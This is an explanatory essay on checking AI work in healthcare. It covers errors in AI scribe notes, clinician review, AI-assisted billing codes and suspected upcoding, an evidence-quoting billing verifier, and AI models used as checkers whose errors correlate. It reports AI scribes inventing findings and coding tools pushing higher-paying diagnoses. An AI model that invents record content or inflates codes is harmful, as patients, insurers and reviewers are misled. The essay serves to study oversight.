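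Doctors seem to catch obvious inventions more easily. One of the 50 emergency drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the description, and the least experienced left it in. This was only one error, though, and it concerned a physical procedure that a doctor would probably have remembered.

Automation bias could make written errors harder to catch, since an AI's prose sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a related effect in an experiment with 46 physicians. The physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source the AI cited supported its answer.

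| When the AI disagreed with the physician | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician adopted its answer | 34% | 77% |
| AI wrong: physician resisted its answer | 92% | 35% |

The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they already believed the answer. Even so, the pattern gives designers reason to doubt that links to evidence will make people more critical. If an AI scribe links each sentence of a note to a line of the transcript, the links might help a doctor check the note, or they might only make it look already checked.

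### Google's overseeing doctors

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, studied a more ambitious arrangement in which Google's AI used text chat to interview actors playing patients, without giving medical advice. The AI then drafted a SOAP note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. An experienced primary-care doctor read both alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors handled the same 60 scenarios under the same rules.

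The overseeing doctors accepted 93.3% of the AI's messages, with or without edits. They did not know who had conducted each interview, and they accepted messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, so automation bias can't explain why they accepted so many of the AI's. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the doctors missed errors, which depends on how many of the accepted messages were wrong. In automated scoring, the AI's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, so the doctors probably approved a few messages that led with the wrong diagnosis.

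The doctors thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change, and they reliably removed statements the AI had made up. Yet independent physicians who compared the notes before and after editing found no significant improvement in the quality of care. Editing improved the AI's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. The researchers suggest that the editors and evaluators may have had different ideas of a good note. The setting was also artificial, because the doctors could not ask the patient a quick question. Still, the study is a reason not to use the amount of editing as a measure of safety, since doctors can change a lot in a note without fixing its important problems.

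### What happens in ordinary clinics

Outside experiments, doctors vary widely in how much of an AI draft they change. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 American physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that the physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. They still considered 94.7% free of significant errors. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words and another 69.3%, with a median of 9%. The physicians signed nearly 15% of notes without edits, according to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026).

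The 15% figure doesn't measure carelessness, since a doctor may leave a note unchanged because it is correct. The 94.7% figure is no more conclusive, because the doctors who rated the drafts also signed them, and any error they overlooked would not have been counted.

British GPs report similar differences. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 who used these tools, and 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. The GPs had more trouble with the tools when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history. Doctors will also find these visits the hardest to remember accurately.

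### Keeping the recording

The reviewers who found half of the omissions had the source beside them, and Google's overseeing doctors had the transcript on the same screen as the note. If an AI scribe deletes the recording after drafting the note, the doctor can check the draft only against memory.

A transcript is only a partial substitute for the audio, since it may already contain the mistake. If the speech recognition turns one drug into another, the note will match the transcript, just as the San Francisco bar-code scan matched the wrong order. Only the audio can show what the patient said, and even it misses gestures, such as pointing to the sore knee or holding up a box of tablets. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all of the omissions that occurred with sound alone.

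Hospitals have good reasons to delete recordings. The recordings contain intimate details, a thief or a litigant might obtain them, and some patients would say less if they knew the hospital would keep the audio for years. Keeping recordings for only a limited period would address many of these concerns. The doctor could check the note against the audio before signing, and the hospital could use the audio for some weeks afterwards to audit a random sample and investigate complaints. It could then delete most recordings and keep only those linked to a reported error, with the patient's agreement. If a hospital deletes every recording immediately, nobody can later establish how accurate its notes are.

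### The time that checking takes

Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save doctors time, but checking the notes thoroughly can take as much time as the scribes save. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 15-minute consultation contains roughly 2,250 words, which take about nine minutes to read. A doctor with 20 patients a day would spend three hours reading transcripts. Even without reading transcripts, clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half for 20 patients.

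Measured savings look small by comparison. In a healthcare newsletter, Patel reports that documentation time fell by 16 minutes and that after-hours paperwork did not change. If that means 16 minutes a day, a doctor who sees 20 patients saves 48 seconds on each. That figure presumably already accounts for the time doctors spent checking notes, so spending more than 48 extra seconds per patient on checks would mean the scribe slows them down. Hospitals had used the savings to schedule an extra half a visit a week, which leaves even less time for checking.

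AI-drafted messages to patients raise the same problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors. The drafts often lacked clinical context, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that in some cases they could add to the doctor's work.

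A doctor with less than a minute to check a note will catch more by going straight to the parts where scribes' errors do the most harm than by skimming the whole note. The audit suggests five: allergies and medicines, any examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and any test or treatment recorded as done. The drawback of a short list is that errors elsewhere will get even less attention than before.

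### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

Regulators have mostly responded to the risk of AI errors by requiring a professional to review the output, known as having a clinician in the loop. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. There is a sound case for this. The doctor was in the room and is often the only person who knows what happened there. Reviewers also catch errors, sometimes most of them. *For the record* cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Finally, a patient who is harmed can hold an identifiable person to account.

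Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who can't reliably carry it. They imagine a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means extra paperwork, a worried patient and legal exposure if the tool was right, so the doctor has reasons to go along with the software even when it seems mistaken. The example fits AI scribes less well, because a doctor can correct a wrong dose in a note in seconds without justifying the change to anyone, and the main obstacles to checking notes are limited time and attention.

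Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) also focused on attention. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, they argued that vigilance is too unreliable to depend on and that designers should do more to support it. Some official bodies accept part of this criticism. Delegates at a British regulator's workshop observed that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care has warned clinicians about automation bias when they use scribes, but such a warning still relies on clinicians' vigilance.

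Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, goes further and argues that medical AI should be tested to make sure it works without a human in the loop. This resembles the nuclear engineers' rule that a later safeguard is no excuse for weak design at an earlier level. Simple arithmetic also supports his argument. Suppose that 20% of drafts contain a serious error and that doctors catch 30% of these errors, about the rate in the planted-error experiment. Then 14% of signed notes are still wrong. If the developer halves the number of faulty drafts, that falls to 7%. To reach 7% through better checking alone, doctors would have to catch 65% of the errors, more than the reviewers in *CARE* caught even with software pointing out the omissions. Better drafts might make doctors less careful, but even if doctors caught only 10% of the errors in the improved drafts, 9% of signed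 notes would be wrong, still fewer than 14%.

Testing without the doctor also has limits. Checking a note against the recording can't reveal some errors, such as leaving out a sign the doctor noticed but never mentioned. A developer would also have to choose a standard for passing the test, and the same notes can look mostly sound or almost all faulty depending on the reviewer's instructions.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a hospital can require the software to meet a published error rate on its own and still have a doctor read every note. The disagreement is about what counts as evidence of safety. A signature shows who is responsible for a note, but a hospital can find out whether signed notes are accurate only by comparing a sample of them with the recordings.

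## Checking the codes on insurance claims

In the United States, a signed clinical note is also the basis for a bill. Claims coding translates the patient's record into standard diagnosis and procedure codes, which determine how much an insurer pays. There are about 72,000 billable diagnosis codes and 10,000 procedure codes. The coded claim then goes through several layers of review. Unlike the nurses, pharmacists and radiologists who check drugs and mammograms, each party to an insurance claim makes money from some errors.

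### One claim and its checks

Suppose a woman loses more blood than usual while giving birth. A blood test the next day shows mild anaemia, and her doctor recommends iron tablets. An AI scribe drafts the note and the doctor signs it. Coding software then searches the note and the laboratory results for diagnoses the hospital can bill, and proposes acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, code D62.

That code can raise the price of the whole admission. Insurers mostly pay American hospitals a fixed sum for each inpatient stay, based on the stay's "diagnosis-related group" (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, 2026). A secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group, because patients with complications usually need more care. Upcoding means billing a more severe or complex code than the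 patient's condition or care supports.

| Check | What it compares | What it could reveal about the anaemia code |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's review | Proposed codes with the record | Whether the record mentions anaemia |
| Hospital's internal audit | A sample of codes with the record and the coding rules | Whether the documentation satisfies the rules |
| Automated claim edits | Codes with each other, the date and quantity limits | Almost nothing, since D62 is a valid code for a new mother |
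| Insurer's review | The claim, and sometimes the chart, with the insurer's criteria | Whether the anaemia was severe enough, if somebody reads the chart |
| Government audit of public programmes | Claims with charts, often years later | The same, if auditors select this claim |

Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, advises hospitals to audit AI-assisted codes as rigorously as manual ones. Hospitals may also need to sample claims differently. A bad rule in the software affects every claim of the same kind, so auditors would do well to start with the codes whose use has risen fastest.

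### Who gains from each error

| Error | Who gains | Who loses | Who has a financial reason to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital bills an unsupported diagnosis | Hospital | Insurer, employers and patients | Insurer |
| Hospital leaves out a genuine diagnosis | Insurer | Hospital | Hospital |
| Insurer cuts the payment for a valid code | Insurer | Hospital | Hospital, if the sum justifies an appeal |
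| Private Medicare insurer records an unsupported diagnosis | Insurer | Government | Government |

The last row concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for members with more recorded illness. Here it is the insurers who gain from extra diagnoses. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. It also cites an upcoding lawsuit that one insurer settled in March 2026 and another that Massachusetts filed in May.

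Vendors design their products around these incentives. Wennberg and colleagues cite one that promises hospitals a fivefold return on its coding software, and another that says its scribe brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician each year. Insurers are investing too. Humana expects its AI projects to save more than $100 million over a few years, according to The Daily Herald's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*, though that figure covers more than claims.

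Because an insurer's incentives oppose a hospital's, it is less likely to defer to the hospital's answer than a second nurse is to defer to the first. But it also has a motive to reject valid codes, and two checkers who each favour their own profit won't necessarily agree on the correct code. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, fears an "administrative arms race" in which both sides buy expensive tools that do nothing for patients, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

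Neither the hospital nor the insurer has much reason to look for errors that leave the bill unchanged. A false diagnosis can remain in the patient's medical record after they have settled the payment, and a later doctor may rely on it.

### Two defensible lists for one note

Even a checker with no financial interest would struggle to say which codes are correct. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) compared the codes that two teams had separately assigned to the same 110 outpatient notes. Two clinical coders judged every code and found 202 of one team's 225 codes defensible (89.8%) and 197 of the other's 228 (86.4%).

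Yet the two teams' lists overlapped by only 73%, measured as the number of codes both teams chose divided by the number either team chose, averaged over the notes. Removing the indefensible codes raised the overlap only to 77%, so most of the disagreement was between acceptable answers. For one patient with constipation, each team chose two codes and none matched, but the auditor accepted all four. The teams chose constipation codes of differing specificity, and one team also recorded that the patient had not had a COVID-19 vaccine, while the other recorded quadriplegia.

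Coders differ in what Shing and colleagues call coding style. Some record only the main complaint, while others record every problem in the chart. Some choose the lowest level of visit they can defend, while others choose the highest the note will support. A hospital that told its software to choose the highest supportable level could raise its bills using only defensible codes. Reviewers who examine claims one at a time would find nothing wrong, and only a comparison with other hospitals or earlier years would show the change.

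Disagreement on this scale also complicates auditing. If auditors code each note afresh, they will differ from the hospital on many codes, and most of those differences will be false alarms. They will raise fewer false alarms if they instead judge whether the hospital's code is defensible, but seeing that code first can sway their judgement. A hospital could combine the two methods by having one person code the note independently and another judge only the differences that affect payment, much as screening programmes send disputed mammograms to arbitration.

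### How well AI assigns codes

In 2024 Ali Soroush and colleagues found that general-purpose language models were poor medical coders. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a dozen models, but also identified ways to improve them that take few resources. The usual measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the codes on a reference list and adds few others. A perfect match scores 100.

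| Coder | F1 score on outpatient notes |
|---|---|
| Best model in 2025 with a one-line instruction | 43.0 |
| A 2025 model with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 55.6 |
| A small 2025 model after extra training on 67 notes | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, without a description of coding style | 45.8 to 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, with one | 65.9 to 69.6 |
| One human team scored against the other | between 73 and 84 |

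The last row is calculated from the 73% overlap, and the two 2026 ranges come from scoring the model against each team in turn. All the scores use notes from the same public collection, though not exactly the same selection. A much newer model with a simple instruction scored hardly better than the best 2025 model until Shing and colleagues told it how the reference coders worked. Much of its apparent error therefore came from a difference in coding style. Even with that help, the model matched either team less closely than the teams matched each other.

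Hospital stays are harder to code than outpatient visits and involve larger sums. On records from a Boston hospital, the 2026 model scored 48.8, and describing the coders' style to it did not help. These stays averaged 14.5 codes each, compared with 2.3 for the outpatient visits. The test was also somewhat unfair to the model, because it saw only the discharge summary, while the hospital's coders had used the full record.

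In many of the 2025 errors, the model chose a code close to the correct one in the catalogue. It might choose the code for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, for example, when the patient had no heart failure. That mistake records a serious illness the patient doesn't have and may change the payment. An F1 score counts extra and missing codes equally, so it can't show whether a model's mistakes tend to favour the hospital.

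### The $2.3 billion estimate

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of American insurers, announced that about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding (*New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs*). News reports often omitted the "may".

The research behind the announcement, by Wennberg and colleagues, covered hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 in plans with about 62 million members. Complex cases' share of admissions rose by 13.1 percentage points, to 59.8%, in the tenth of hospitals where complex cases grew fastest, and by 4.2 points in the rest. The researchers calculated what the later admissions would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level. They attributed about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient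 costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to more intensive coding without a matching increase in care.

That method measures the cost of a change in codes. For example, if a complex stay costs $15,000 and a simple one $10,000, a rise in complex stays from 50% to 55% adds $250,000 per 1,000 admissions. The amount is the same whether the patients were sicker, the hospital had previously recorded too little, or the software was adding complications the patients didn't have.

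To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at anaemia after childbirth, where they could compare the diagnosis with blood transfusions, a common treatment.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
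| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

If the newly coded women had been as ill as those coded before, the transfusion rate in the fast-growing hospitals would have tripled to about 2.5%. It rose by only half, so the newly coded women either had milder cases on average or did not have the condition.

But the researchers had sorted the hospitals by growth in this same code, so the first group was bound to show a sharp rise. That group also started at about half the rate of the others, and catching up with them would account for roughly half of the increase. A hospital that had been overlooking anaemia would show that part of the increase even if all its new codes were correct.

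Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, whose members manage hospital finances, objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis," because doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or observation. The insurers' own figures support him, since even in the hospitals with little growth, at most one in seven women with the code received a transfusion.

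An audit of charts provides stronger evidence. One Blue Cross plan examined maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. The system's use of the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Working with an obstetrician, the plan found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. If the audited charts were typical, at least 18% of mothers admitted there had an unsupported diagnosis on their claims.

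That result is hard to explain as better documentation. But the auditors worked for the insurer, and their published account doesn't give the number of charts or the criteria. They also reported no audit of an ordinary hospital or of the same system's charts from 2022, so nobody can tell how much of the problem was new. The researchers chose this system because it was extreme, so its failure rate is weak evidence about the other fast-growing hospitals.

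### Was AI the cause?

The case that AI is boosting hospital billing rests mostly on timing. For *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) analysts started with hospitals that had publicly announced their use of AI or whose vendors had done so. They then searched nationwide for others with "the same patterns we see in known AI adopters". If they counted those hospitals as AI users because their codes had risen, the rise can't also be evidence that AI caused it. BCBSA gives one direct comparison, in which a facility's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, against 0.9% for others in its state, but one facility could easily be a favourable example.

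Coding had also been growing more intensive for years before these tools spread. Wennberg and colleagues cite studies that found the same trend from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019. Inpatient upcoding added an estimated $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, according to a multistate analysis, far more than the insurers now attribute to AI.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, which reports that figure, covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Clinics bill an ordinary visit at one of several levels, depending on its length or the complexity of the doctor's decisions. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose in every system, by 13 to 20 percentage points, and reached 80% in one. The share for returning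 patients rose by 7 to 12 points.

These figures can't isolate the effect of scribes either. The study had no comparison group, and most hospitals adopted the tools late in the period. The billing rules also changed in 2021, putting less weight on a documented history and examination and more on the doctor's decisions or total time. Doctors' offices in general were billing more visits at a higher level too.

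Deliberate fraud may well be rare. Trilliant Health thinks it unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors in unrelated systems. But hospitals can overbill in the same way without conspiring, because they face the same payment rules and many buy the same few products. If a product tends to choose the higher code, every customer's bills will rise together. The shared product is then a common cause of the kind that nuclear engineers look for.

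Hospitals reply that patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association points to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in coding rules, and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital. These trends could explain a gradual rise everywhere, but not why anaemia codes tripled among new mothers in some hospitals and barely moved in others. The association also cites the case-mix index, a common gauge of how ill a hospital's patients are, which rose about 5% from 2019 to 2024. But hospitals calculate that index from their billing codes, so upcoding would raise it too.

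In September 2026 BCBSA published a second estimate, attributing $942 million of its member plans' spending between 2023 and 2025 to a sharp increase in complex cases. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, that moved patients into groups with higher payment rates. The $942 million covers only those plans and probably overlaps with the earlier estimate, so the two shouldn't be added together.

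BCBSA's executives were more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, said that several factors contribute to the trend and that AI tools are "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said there may be "an element of correct coding", though she thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The companies that make the tools blame the billing system instead (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

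The accounting firm PwC named AI as one of five forces that could raise health costs by up to 9% in 2027, and ranked it first among the new ones. But *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026) reports that labour and supplies still account for more of the increase. *UnitedHealthcare CEO* (Becker's) reports that the head of the largest American health insurer does not expect the AI-driven rise to last.

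The chart audit is good evidence that at least one hospital system billed for anaemia its patients didn't have. AI probably helped to increase coding elsewhere, since vendors sell it to find billable diagnoses. The dollar totals are much weaker evidence, because they include an unknown amount of correct coding and of growth that would have happened anyway. Researchers could narrow the range by comparing how billing changed at hospitals that switched on a tool with how it changed over the same period at similar hospitals that had not yet done so.

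Accurate coding can lead to overpayment. Whaley says many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but some make no difference to the patient's care. If the price of a complicated stay was set when coders recorded only serious anaemia, paying it for every mild case gives hospitals more money for the same work. Checking individual claims will not correct this, because the fault is in the price.

### Comparing the code with the note or with the care

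Trilliant Health suggests that insurers could easily settle the matter by checking whether the AI-written documentation matches their requirements. That check would catch coding software that adds a diagnosis the note doesn't mention, but it would miss errors in the note itself. AI scribes sometimes record findings and diagnoses that nobody stated.

Suppose the scribe turns "a bit anaemic" into "acute blood loss anaemia". The coding software assigns D62, and an auditor finds that the code matches the note. They would also match if the woman really had lost a dangerous amount of blood, so the auditor can't tell from this check whether she did. If one vendor supplies both the scribe and the coding software, its wish to increase revenue could influence both.

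Treatment records can be used to check the codes because they are made separately. The blood bank issues a transfusion, a pharmacist dispenses iron, and a nurse records giving it, all without consulting the billing software. If codes and treatment rise together, patients were probably sicker, but if only the codes rise, somebody should read the charts. Bank reconciliation similarly compares a company's books with the bank's separate records.

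For a single patient, however, a missing transfusion is very weak evidence of a coding error, because most women with genuine anaemia don't receive one. Where coding is accurate, an insurer that refused every anaemia code without a transfusion would reject mostly valid claims. Across thousands of admissions, the comparison can identify a hospital worth auditing. But it might stop working once hospitals know about it, since they could order cheap iron tablets for everybody with a low blood count.

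Laboratory results are also independent of the note, but a low haemoglobin reading shows only that the woman was anaemic. The higher payment is for anaemia that needed extra care, so an auditor needs both the test result and some record of what the staff did about it. BCBSA complains that many of the new diagnoses could come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find.

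### Automatic downcoding and one-second denials

Insurers have responded to higher codes partly with automatic downcoding, in which their own software lowers the code on a claim and the insurer pays the smaller sum. The American Hospital Association, which represents one side in these disputes, says that insurers often do this without looking at the medical record and often reverse the decision when a hospital appeals. Downcoding without the record is a weak check whoever does it, because a program that uses only the claim can flag a code as expensive or unusual but can't determine whether it is right.

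Appeals give some idea of how often insurers are wrong. KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* includes a report that independent reviewers overturned between 30% and 78% of the denials they reviewed. The true error rate could be well below that, because people mostly appeal when they have a strong case. But an insurer keeps the money from every wrong decision that nobody appeals. If it wrongly takes $40 from a claim and an appeal would cost the hospital $50 in staff time, the hospital will sensibly not appeal.

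Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician always reviews any clinical denial by a Blue Cross company. How much this protects patients depends on how thorough the review is. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would cover the procedure. If it wasn't, a doctor could sign the denial as part of a batch without opening the patient's file. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anybody care, because it took place after treatment.

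At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Spending three minutes on each would have taken 15,000 hours. Their signatures recorded a medical review, but in practice the software had made the decisions alone. A doctor who signs an AI-written note without reading it adds just as little review, though that doctor has at least met the patient.

Lawmakers and courts have begun to examine whether a clinician's signature reflects a real review. A California law that took effect in January 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. In the same year, federal judges allowed parts of lawsuits over automated denials by Cigna and UnitedHealth to go ahead, without ruling on whether either company had broken the law. The American Hospital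 Association (2026) has asked the government for independent physician review of denials and limits on automatic downcoding. It also recommends that vendors test coding tools for invented content.

A rule that a clinician must make the decision is hard to enforce. Regulators could ask insurers how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they open the patient's chart, and how often they disagree with the software. If a reviewer almost never disagrees, the software may be excellent, or the reviewer may not be reading the cases. Only a second reading of a sample of those cases would show which.

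### Software that must quote its evidence

Having to show its grounds makes it harder for a checker to approve claims without examining them. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a system with this requirement and tested it on invented German claims.

Ordinary program rules handle everything that needs no judgment. They confirm that a code existed on the date of treatment, that the quantity is within its limit, and that no two codes exclude each other. A language model then judges, for each item separately, whether the documentation supports it, contradicts it, or lacks something the rule requires. If it answers "supports" or "contradicts", it must quote the passage word for word. The program discards the verdict if the quotation isn't in the documentation. It approves a claim only when every item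 has passed. If the rules or the evidence are incomplete, it abstains, unless something else on the claim already requires rejection.

The researchers ran four models on 36 cases, once within this system and once with the model judging the whole claim alone.

| Model | Correct outcomes, with the system | Correct outcomes, model alone | Wrong approvals, with the system | Wrong approvals, model alone |
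|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Across the four models, wrong approvals fell from 16 to 6, mostly because one weak model improved, while correct outcomes fell from 118 to 111. Part of the drop in correct outcomes came from requiring quotations. In the main test and a variant of it, the program discarded 21 verdicts because they lacked a valid quotation, and 19 of them had been right. In one case, the documentation stated that no examination had taken place. The model correctly rejected the charge for an examination but quoted nothing, so the program abstained.

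Each abstention makes work for a person, and frequent needless ones could cause the same fatigue as drug alerts. But each comes with a reason, such as a missing quotation or an unknown code, so the person knows where to begin. Abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong approval does much more harm than taking a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The test can't show how often abstentions would occur in practice, because an AI model drafted the short cases and two of the researchers edited them.

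The search for the quotation is also crude. It checks only that the words appear in the documentation, not whether they are relevant, and even a single matching letter can pass. It cannot establish whether the documentation is true. In the new mother's case, the software could accurately quote "acute blood loss anaemia" from a note the scribe had exaggerated.

Telling the models exactly what each billing rule requires may help more with that problem. All four became better at noticing missing information when they had the requirements. One caught 13 of 14 gaps with them and 7 without. A rule for the anaemia code could require a haemoglobin result and a record of the treatment or monitoring that followed. If the software had to take those from the laboratory and medication systems, an exaggerated sentence in the note would no longer be enough to support the charge.

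## Using one AI system to check another

Carefully reading every AI-written note or code takes up much of the time the software saves. A second AI system can read each one for a few cents, and developers now commonly use one language model to check another. This protects patients only if the second model detects the first one's mistakes. Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would not fail in the same cases.

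### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The method, called N-version programming, applies von Neumann's vote to software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using paired programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden.

Knight and Leveson published the first rigorous test of the idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Leveson is the safety engineer who later criticised the Swiss cheese model.) Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and accepted only versions that passed 200 tests. They then ran a million random tests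 and compared each version's output with a trusted program's.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. Yet at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight versions failed.

Some students had made the same subtle mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others covered only one of the two possible arrangements when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. About half of the faults involved more than one version. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may remove one-off slips and leave behind the misconceptions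 that people share. If so, the errors that remain in a heavily tested AI product may also be mainly those that other checkers tend to overlook.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

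Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three taking a majority vote failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, because no two members shared a fault. In the other 5,452, members did share faults, and these groups must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program.

### How often language models make the same mistake

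Language models often share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Some of this agreement is unavoidable because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

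Shared mistakes also distort measurements. When the researchers graded models against another model's answers, those less accurate than the grading model scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. A vendor that uses an AI judge to measure its scribe's error rate may underestimate it for the same reason.

Adding more judges brings little improvement if they are all alike. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

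k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel of nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. On the three sets of questions Kohli used, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators.

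People often disagree on these questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. An institution also wouldn't know which judge was best without an answer key. Even so, the result gives little reason to treat an AI panel's unanimous verdict as proof.

The usual remedy is to choose a checker from a different developer, as the scribe audit did for its panel. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 models that judged whether claims were true. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The fraction that both accept is

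p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Those figures come from classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An example with invented error rates shows why the checker's own accuracy can matter more than its family:

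| Pair of checkers | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Each accepts 20% of false claims, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Each accepts 20%, different families | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| One accepts 20% and the other 10%, same family | 0.36 | 6.3% |

A more accurate checker may share more of its errors with the first model, as Kim and colleagues found. In this example, though, the correlation between their errors would have to rise to about 0.65 to cancel the benefit of the checker's higher accuracy.

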